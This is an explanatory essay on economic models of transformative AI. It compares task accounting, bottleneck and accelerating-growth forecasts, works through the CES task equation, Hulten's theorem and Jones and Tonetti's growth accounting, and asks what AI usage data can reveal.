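# Whether data on AI use can tell economic theories of transformative AI apart

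## What the theories claim and what usage data record

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, takes this definition from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition depends on AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities, so testing an AI system's skill cannot establish whether it is transformative. Economists have to look for changes in output, wages, prices and the division of income, and they disagree widely about what they will find.

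Published forecasts of the extra growth from AI run from under 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) puts the gain in productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percent a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The median economist in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expects total US growth of 2.5 percent a year to 2050, and 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think there is about an even chance that widespread automation will cause explosive growth by the end of the century, which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year.

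AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares an earlier version of Acemoglu's ten-year total with an annual growth rate of 18 percent from Korinek's scenarios, and describes the gap as 25-fold. When both figures are expressed as annual rates, the gap is more than two hundredfold. The article attributes the spread in estimates to three questions about mechanism: which tasks AI can do, whether institutions will let firms use it for those tasks, and whether AI can automate discovery.

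### The task equation

Most formal forecasts use a version of a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either workers or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. For example, an accountancy office might have five tasks that each account for a fifth of its costs: keeping the books, drafting reports, answering letters, meeting clients and signing off accounts. If AI let the office keep ten times as many books and draft ten times as many reports for the same money, the increase in its output would depend on how well the extra books and drafts made up for having no more client meetings than before.

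The standard way to write this is

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ · xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where

- Y is output, set to 1 at the start;
- xᵢ is the volume of task i relative to its starting level;
- ωᵢ is task i's share of spending at the start, here one fifth;
- σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity aggregate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) and *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) both start from it.

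The elasticity σ has an exact meaning. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Below 1 the tasks are complements: use rises by less than the price falls, so the cheaper task takes a smaller share of spending. Above 1 they are substitutes, and the cheaper task takes a larger share. At zero the office needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the scarcest one sets the total. The equation gives these results for the office, with hours on the other tasks held fixed:

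| σ | Output if two tasks rise tenfold | Output if two tasks become unlimited | Output if four tasks become unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 3.48 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Moving the bookkeepers to client meetings would raise the ceilings but not remove them. The last column shows why economists argue over seemingly small differences in σ. As σ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the ceiling with one human task left rises from two to eleven times the starting output.

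The same equation also determines two quantities that appear in official statistics. Factor shares are the parts of income that go to workers (the labour share) and to owners of capital (the capital share). In the task model, the labour share is the share of total spending that goes to tasks people still do. When σ is below 1, AI has two opposing effects on the labour share. Automating a task moves its whole wage bill to capital, even if the cost saving is small. But the automated task then gets cheaper and takes up less of total spending, which leaves a larger share for the tasks people still do.

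Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. To calculate it, statisticians subtract the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If output grows 3 percent, labour 1 percent and capital 3 percent, and the shares are 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, the remainder is 3 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.2 percent. Because it is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and anything else that affected output that year.

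### Three families, largely one equation

The forecasts are based on three families of theory. These are mostly versions of this equation with different assumptions about how many tasks AI affects and how soon, how large σ is, and whether AI also produces ideas.

Korinek and colleagues show how much changing the first setting alone can raise output. They hold σ at 0.5 in three scenarios for 2030. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of the economy's tasks, firms use it for a fifth of the work in those tasks, and output ends 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks and firms use it for 60 percent of the work in them. The saving per use is also larger, and machines take over more of the work outright. Output ends 32 percent higher than without AI, and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

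Task accounting, which includes Acemoglu's estimate, adds up the savings on the tasks that AI affects within about a decade. It assumes that AI has a limited reach and produces no new ideas. The value of σ barely changes the total when the savings are small.

In bottleneck models, AI spreads to many more tasks, but σ is well below 1, so the tasks left to people limit total output. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. In their model, AI helps produce ideas and growth speeds up, but only to 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite by around 2060. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

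Models of accelerating growth assume that AI gets that far quickly, but they do not need a high σ. The research group Epoch AI uses about 0.6 in its growth model, *GATE* (2025), and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.67 for calibrated models of AI-driven growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in GATE can still pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent.

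Suppose that at σ = 0.6, 30 percent of tasks became free and the workers moved to the remaining 70 percent. By a rough calculation, output would rise about 2.4-fold. Over five years, that is growth of close to 20 percent a year without any new ideas. Growth would then fall back unless AI reached more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu count a surge of this kind, possibly a temporary one, among their three arguments for explosive growth. Their other two arguments are for more lasting growth: an economy can build AI workers out of its own output, which it cannot do with people, and a larger workforce makes more discoveries.

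σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, which is different from how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) calls AI transformative when capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. That can happen even with σ below 1, because machines and workers are interchangeable within any task that both can do. Once machines can do every task, capital can replace labour everywhere, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The paper also finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be. The third setting therefore matters much less on its own than popular accounts of self-improving AI suggest, and more in combination with the first.

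Some of the disagreement lies outside the equation. Regulation can keep AI out of tasks it could do well, and capital may be slow to arrive. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes that the group's model lets AI without a body replace human labour in every task, when in practice many tasks would require robots. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave room for accounts of history in which institutions drive growth, and those accounts don't correspond to any setting of the task model.

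Still, where the theories share an equation, testing one against another often means estimating its parameters. Korinek and colleagues say where theirs come from. They take the share of tasks that AI affects from records of how people use Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, whose institute published the paper. The extent of use comes from US Census Bureau surveys of firms, the saving per use from trials and studies of leading users, and research spending from the national accounts. Their σ traces back to a 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations, made before the AI in question existed. They assume the values for 2030.

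An elasticity estimated in one setting does not always apply in another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that an economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour combines too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI and workers inside a firm. Estimates also depend on the form of the equation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the same 27 observations yield an elasticity between computing power and researchers of 2.6 under one specification and about zero under another.

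### Kinds of data

Four kinds of data bear on these parameters, and each has its own blind spots.

| Kind of data | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs sorted into occupational tasks | Which tasks people bring to one AI system, and whether it does the work or assists | Other systems, work done without AI, whether the result was any use |
| Surveys of workers and firms | Who uses AI and who does not, across all providers | Fine detail on tasks; answers depend on memory and wording |
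| Spending and prices | What buyers pay, and how fast the cost of a given capability falls | Free use, and any benefit beyond the price |
| National accounts | Output, hours, capital and factor shares for the whole economy | Which part of a change AI caused, and most unpaid use at home |

Provider logs are the newest of these and the closest to the task model. Researchers match conversations to lists of the tasks in each occupation and compute task coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks for which they observe AI use. They also separate automation, where AI does the task instead of a person, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. Korinek and colleagues use a measure that weights tasks by the time workers spend on them and counts assistive use at one half. The one-half weight is a convention, and a different weight would change the estimate of AI's reach. They call the measure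 a proxy for AI use in general "rather than a census of it".

If σ is below 1, a task takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, so a country can spend little on AI and still use it very heavily. Official data also don't show how much work has been automated. Jones and Tonetti can measure almost every term in their growth accounting from these data, but not the share of tasks that machines have taken over. They estimated that share by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool about the history of automation, a step they call "heroic".

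Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a longer list of indicators that also includes energy use, interest rates and the turnover of firms. Interest rates and share prices differ from the other indicators because they reflect what investors expect and can move well before output does. AI Frontiers suggests tracking the production of ideas through patents per dollar of research spending and the success rates of clinical trials.

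### When an observation discriminates

An observation helps to choose between two theories when it is much more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability under the first theory by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the first theory against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, so the observation does little to tell the theories apart.

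How strongly a test favours one theory over another can depend on the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory of accelerating growth gives a 10 percent chance of US growth above 6 percent in some year before 2030, and task accounting gives a 0.1 percent chance. Such a year would be 100 times as likely under the acceleration theory, so seeing one would take someone from even odds to 99 percent confidence in acceleration. The absence of such a year is only about 1.1 times as likely under task accounting, so it would raise the same person's confidence in task accounting from 50 to 53 percent.

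Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the probability of an observation under each theory, but most of the theories don't include such probabilities. Korinek and colleagues decline to give any for their scenarios. Potlogea and Ho consider their model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true, so if it proved wrong, that would be very weak evidence against the theory behind it. Anyone calculating the ratio therefore has to supply some of the probabilities, and careful people may choose different ones.

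Two theories are observationally equivalent over a body of data when they give it the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and more data of the same kind will not change it. Near-equivalence is easy to produce. If AI raises two of the office's five tasks by 10 percent instead of tenfold, output rises by between 3.6 and 3.9 percent at every σ in the table, and that difference is too small to see in any national statistic.

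## The view that gains equal the tasks affected times the savings on each

For small changes, the gain in productivity equals the affected tasks' share of total cost times the average saving on them. This is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, and it lets economists leave σ out of the calculation. For a 10 percent change on two of the office's tasks, which make up 40 percent of costs, the theorem gives a gain of 10 percent of 40 percent, or 4 percent. That is close to the 3.6 to 3.9 percent that the full equation gives.

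σ drops out because the office has already divided its budget so that an extra dollar buys about as much in one task as in another. When bookkeeping gets slightly cheaper, moving staff between tasks adds almost nothing to the direct saving, and σ only describes how much the office would rearrange. Korinek and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any constant-returns technology, provided the economy is efficient. Total productivity also changes by the same amount whether AI replaces a worker or speeds one up, as long as the cost falls equally.

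Task accounting applies this theorem to AI. The economists Haskel and Corrado describe it as the prevailing method among studies whose estimates of AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. The method is attractive because it disciplines the estimates. Researchers can estimate each input separately, and even an impressive tool that cuts costs by a quarter on a twentieth of the economy produces a total gain of only about 1 percent.

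### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplies four numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out where each one comes from.

1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9 percent of GDP. This comes from a 2023 study that rated whether language models could significantly cut the time each task takes.
2. Using AI pays in 23 percent of the exposed tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision. Multiplied by the first input, it leaves 4.6 percent of the economy affected.
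3. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks. This is the average of a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer-support staff.
4. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks. AI saves nothing on the rest, so the saving on total cost is about 15 percent.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7 percent over ten years. The April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* gave 0.71 percent and the published version gives 0.66 percent, so both figures circulate.

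Acemoglu argues that even this is too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent studied easy tasks. An easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. AI Frontiers gives transcribing audio and computing a tax return as examples. A hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire, depends heavily on context and has no objective outcome to learn from. On such tasks, AI can only imitate what people usually do, so Acemoglu expects smaller savings. Allowing for hard tasks lowered the draft's total to less than 0.55 percent.

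The best argument for a low estimate of the gains is that researchers run trials on tasks where they can score the results, and AI should do well on those tasks. Anyone who applies the trial results to the whole economy assumes that AI will do as well on work that isn't scored.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. They take exposure from a study that starts from the abilities jobs require rather than from individual tasks, which raises exposure to 60 percent. They interpret the 23 percent as the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective at current costs, and raise it to 50 percent because computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. To estimate the savings on each task, they add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because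 its task was so narrowly defined.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

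Exposure accounts for almost half of the gap on a proportional scale, profitability for about a third and the labour saving for the remaining sixth. Exposure is also the least well supported of Aghion and Bunel's changes, because their source does not measure shares of GDP and they assume that the GDP share would be similar. Across all the values they consider plausible, the estimated gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the same accounting, based on Claude logs, gives 0.7 to 1.8 points.

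As a check, Aghion and Bunel look at earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom of the late 1990s. They expect AI's boost to growth to end, as those did, once the whole economy has adopted AI.

In this formula, using AI in more tasks can raise productivity only by a limited amount. If AI were profitable to use in every task in the economy and still saved 27 percent of labour costs, productivity would rise by about 15 percent over ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. Even approaching explosive growth would require much larger savings on each task.

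### What has happened to the inputs

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023, and at least one of them, the 23 percent, is out of date as a limit on which tasks AI would touch. Korinek and colleagues estimate from Claude records that by late 2025 people were using AI significantly in tasks that make up 14 percent of the economy's work, even with assistive use counted at half weight. That is about three times the 4.6 percent for which Acemoglu expected AI to be profitable within a decade.

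Acemoglu's estimate has held up better as a forecast of how much work AI would do. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of the work within the affected tasks at only 10 percent in mid-2026, or 1.4 percent of all work. They take the gain per use to be between 0.30 and 0.45 in logs, equivalent to a cost reduction of 26 to 36 percent. With labour's share at 0.6, the formula gives a productivity gain so far of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, roughly 40 to 60 percent of Acemoglu's published ten-year total. In their modest scenario, which they regard as uneventful, the gain would reach 0.7 percent by the start of 2030, matching his ten-year total several years early. These gains are calculated from usage, and nobody has observed them in productivity statistics.

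The 27 percent saving looks less dated. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes field experiments in which nearly 5,000 software developers completed 26 percent more tasks a week, or about 21 percent less time per task, and a trial in which law students finished assignments 50 to 130 percent faster. It also reports that 35.9 percent of American workers were using generative AI by December 2025.

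### What the theory leaves no room for

Acemoglu's version would lose support if AI use spread quickly into hard tasks, if savings per task kept growing, or if total gains were well above the sum the formula gives. Only the last would count against the formula itself, because someone who saw the first two could enter larger numbers in it, as Aghion and Bunel did.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that if firms automate easy tasks first, returns should diminish as AI moves into harder ones. The theory therefore makes a fairly sharp prediction that as coverage widens, savings will be smaller on the tasks most recently added. Wages are a weaker test. AI Frontiers suggests that Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in cognitive occupations ends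 11.5 percent below where it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations, including the trades, ends 34 percent above. Both sides should therefore expect writers' pay to fall and electricians' pay to rise, and only the size of the gap would distinguish the two views.

There is already some evidence that savings grow. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of thirteen language models or none, and timed them on tasks from their professions. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by a further 8 percent. The yearly improvement was 10.7 percent on analytical tasks and 4.8 percent on tasks that involved several steps with outside tools. The second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but participants had only a chat window with limited tool access. This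 split does not match Acemoglu's, because writing an analytical report, where the gains were large, is harder to score than building a Gantt chart, where they were small.

Another of Merali's findings favours the cautious side. On the analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, but people working with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. As long as a person revises the result, the employer may never benefit from part of the improvement in the models.

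Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect growing savings from automation in general. In their account, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, because machines have improved faster than workers by at least 3 percentage points a year. At that minimum rate, the task is about 26 percent cheaper after ten years and 59 percent cheaper after thirty. The ten-year figure is nearly identical to Acemoglu's one-off saving, so with a decade of data, researchers could distinguish the two accounts by how the saving grew from year to year, but not by its average.

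### Large changes and the ten-year defence

Merali puts the growing savings into Acemoglu's formula, and the result shows how the formula fails when changes are large. He projects that AI will make workers 175 percent more productive on exposed tasks and assumes that using it will be profitable in all of them. His calculation, 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, gives a gain of 20 percent over the decade. But the formula uses the cost saving, and making workers 175 percent more productive cuts costs by only 64 percent. With a 5 percent improvement, the two numbers would be nearly the same. Here, using the cost saving lowers the projected gain from 20 percent to 7 percent.

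The exact gain depends on σ. If workers and capital can move freely between tasks, the task equation converts Merali's projection into a gain of 9.7 percent when σ is 0.5, 12.2 percent when it is 1, and 19.9 percent when it is 2. His figure is therefore right only if tasks are good substitutes for one another, which few of the models in this debate assume. If using AI were profitable in only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, as in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 2 percent.

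Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derive the general correction to Hulten's theorem. The correction depends on elasticities of substitution and on the links between industries. They estimate that such effects took 20 percentage points off cumulative US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, because slow-improving sectors grew as a share of total sales. Accounting for the same kind of effect almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Where tasks are complements, the formula tends to overstate large gains and understate large losses, so showing that it fails does not by itself support a higher forecast.

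Defenders of task accounting reply that Acemoglu forecasts only ten years ahead, which is too soon for such corrections to build up. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues mostly support this. In their middle scenario for 2030, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.032 in logs, and the exact solution is 0.029. Even with the extreme scenario's inputs, the formula gives about 15 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. It becomes useless only near complete automation. In the earlier example where 30 percent of tasks became free, the true gain was about 2.4-fold, while the formula gives 30 percent if the saving is a percentage and infinity if it is in logs.

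The ten-year defence therefore supports the arithmetic more than the forecast, because the inputs can be large even over a short horizon. The extreme scenario takes less than six years from its 2024 baseline. Leaving out new ideas matters little over that period, at least in this model, where AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent even in the extreme case. Leaving out investment matters more, because Hulten's formula measures productivity, and firms also build more capital when AI makes it more useful. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and output gains 32 percent while productivity gains 13 percent.

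## The view that unautomated tasks hold back growth

Bottleneck models address a case that Hulten's formula handles badly, where AI makes some tasks almost free. In these models, the tasks that people still do then limit total output. The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, grow as a share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

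Aghion and colleagues also wanted to explain why growth and labour's share of income stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while machines took over one task after another. In an earlier model of automation by Joseph Zeira, which in effect sets σ at 1, growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by labour's share, so automation should raise growth as it lowers that share. With technical progress of 1.33 percent a year, a fall in labour's share from two thirds to a half would raise growth from 2 to 2.7 percent. A σ below 1 can reconcile automation with stable growth and a stable labour share, because automation then has opposing effects on capital's share, and Aghion and colleagues find conditions under which these effects cancel. Capital's share then stays well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything. They show that the same mechanism can prevent explosive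 growth when AI automates research.

### A worked example

Suppose that an economy has many equally important tasks, that people do all of them, and that σ is 0.5. AI then takes over a share s of the tasks. The task equation reduces to

Y = 1 / [ s/a + (1 − s)/h ]

where a is the volume of AI's tasks and h the volume of the human tasks, each relative to its starting level. Let s be 0.5, and let the people on the remaining tasks carry on as before. If AI raises the volume of its tasks tenfold, output rises to 1.82 times its old level. A hundredfold increase gives 1.98, and an unlimited one gives exactly 2. The general ceiling is 1/(1−s).

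This leaves the displaced workers idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as many workers as before, and the ceiling becomes 1/(1−s)². With half the tasks automated, output quadruples instead of doubling. For other values of σ, the exponent on 1/(1−s) is σ/(1−σ) if the displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1−σ) if they move.

| Share of tasks AI does without limit | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
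|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the gain from automating a given set of tasks comes early. A tenfold improvement in half of the tasks already captures 82 percent of the possible increase in output, so later progress on those tasks adds little. Automating more tasks raises output far more, especially when few tasks remain. A bottleneck model can therefore produce decades of modest growth followed by a very rapid rise.

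Jones uses a two-task version of this example in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in an article he completed before becoming a paid employee of Anthropic that June. He points out that a desktop computer has almost 100 million times the power of the best machines of the 1970s, but economists, who still have to decide which hypothesis to test, have not become 100 million times more productive. In his May 2026 slides, he applies the first row of the table to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer.

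The results for larger parts of the economy depend heavily on what happens to the workers. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, and they put such work at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published article by the journal's managing editor, reports a 19 percent gain, but with cognitive labour as half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with σ at 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to Jones and Tonetti's paper as of July.

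The formula behind these gains assumes that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If the cognitive workers in Jones and Tonetti's calculation instead moved to the other human tasks and doubled the workforce there, while capital stayed the same, the task equation would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is still small for unlimited cognitive work, but it is two and a half times the published figure.

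### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti use official accounts to work out how much past growth came from automation. They have data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries, including computers and retail, from 1987 to 2017. Their central equation is

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

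Machine improvement and human improvement are the rates at which machines and workers get better at the tasks they already do. The baseline is human improvement plus any productivity growth that doesn't come from better machines or better workers.

Nobody observes the baseline directly. In private business, the effective productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of this growth came from automation, because workers could concentrate on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. In the model, that part equals the automation rate (the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1 − σ. Jones and Tonetti put the automation rate at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, which gives 2.4 percent. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.

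So machines have to account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35, and with unrounded figures the equation implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The figure is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. They justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

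The estimated gap between machines and people was at least 5 points in every sector in the January 2026 draft, and at least 3 in the March version.

The automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT, is the least reliable input. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. Averaged over tasks, the estimates imply that machines did a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a disclaimer at the start of the January draft, Jones and Tonetti call this method the key "weak link" in the results and warn that the numbers are likely to change. They still describe the numbers in the March version as preliminary.

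Jones and Tonetti also test how much their results depend on ChatGPT's answers. When they halve the automation rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline rises to as much as 1.1 percent, almost all of productivity growth. The accounts would then no longer show that machines improved meaningfully faster than people.

The same caution applies to their best-known exercise, which estimates how productivity would have grown if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only on the tasks they were already doing. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, compared with 42 percent in reality, and further improvement in machines then adds almost nothing. At least 87 percent of productivity growth disappears, compared with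 essentially all of it in the January draft.

The loss falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ at 0.5. The second figure implies that productivity would have declined for seventy years without further automation. That is hard to believe, which suggests that σ is below 0.5 or that ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is too high. The exercise supports a low σ only if that estimate is about right.

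### From past automation to future growth

To project future output, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. Research uses part of the economy's output, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. When this loop continues at its historical pace, output in the January draft is 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The 2060 figure is 13 percent in the March version and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May.

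All of these gains are measured against a trend of constant growth, so AI that only kept growth at 2 percent would count as producing no gain. But Jones thinks growth might have slowed without a succession of new technologies, since ideas become harder to find within any one field. If so, 150 years of steady 2 percent growth is weak evidence of how much electricity or computing contributed, and AI could be very valuable without ever raising output above trend.

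The model behind the modest near-term figures also implies very fast growth in the distant future. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 for private business, which implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes generations to approach that rate. In the January draft, Φ was above 1. The revision changed the long-run prediction from explosive growth to fast but steady growth, but it moved the 2060 forecast by only six percentage points.

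In the fast version of the model, which treats the whole economy like the computer industry, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Economic growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 in the March version and reaches 13 percent in the May slides. But growth in the March simulation starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the historical American rate. The simulation is better read as an illustration of what rapid automation could do than as a forecast of when it will happen.

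### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make a broader case that doesn't depend on Jones and Tonetti's calibration. Both economists are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, and they show that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking parameters. They argue that growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years would nonetheless require five things to hold together:

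1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

On the first condition, Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth only with long and variable lags. The second condition is the weak-link argument stated in terms of demand. A sector's contribution to GDP growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of spending, so a sector growing 50 percent a year adds 10 points if it takes 20 percent of spending, but only 2.5 points once its share has dropped to 5 percent. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards whatever AI does not fully automate, such as messy jobs, services that people value because a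 person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs such as land.

They propose a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a year and have bet money against much faster growth. They suggest thinking about levels before growth rates, because an economy that doubles in 15 years is growing at only 4.7 percent a year. By the same arithmetic, the economy becomes about 1.4 times as rich per person over 15 years under Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration. People who agree that bottlenecks matter can therefore still disagree about whether AI will roughly double the growth rate.

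Listing the conditions makes double-digit growth look less likely than it should. Five independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding, would all hold only 17 percent of the time. But these conditions are not independent, because AI capable enough to automate the whole economy quickly would probably automate much of research too. Some of them also may not be necessary. If fully automating production is enough on its own, as Trammell and Korinek found, the fifth condition is not needed. The second is harder to avoid, because it concerns how GDP is added up and applies however capable AI becomes.

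### Objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation reasonable but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth. Little in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

One of Coey's proposals is to add digital labour, meaning AI workers whose number grows with investment. Slow growth in human labour is the model's main drag on output, and AI workers that firms could buy might remove it. However, the model already includes capital, which also grows with investment and can replace people within a task. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that the calibration leaves to people for decades. For example, more copies of an AI system would not help a kindergarten if none of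 them could run a classroom. The objection is therefore strongest as a claim about the automation rate, because a technology that learns many kinds of work at once may take over human tasks faster than combine harvesters and spreadsheets did.

Bayesian Investor makes that claim directly. The post accepts the model's structure but predicts general-purpose robots at about human level around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The post argues that σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links. But σ would still determine how much the remaining bottlenecks held back output, and the post expects energy to be one of them. The robot forecast also relies largely on extrapolating from progress in cognitive tasks to physical ones.

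Coey's other main proposal concerns joint production. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer doesn't make anyone better at a task that people still do. But much AI use is assistive, and assistance with a bottleneck task is very valuable. In the worked example, once AI can do an unlimited amount of half the tasks, making it better at those tasks adds nothing to output, but making people 20 percent more productive at the other tasks raises output by 20 percent.

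Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. In the version of the model where people keep some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to that rate. If AI helped people improve by 2 percent a year, long-run growth would be 2 percent. AI providers' logs can show how much AI use is assistive, but not whether the assisted tasks are the ones limiting output.

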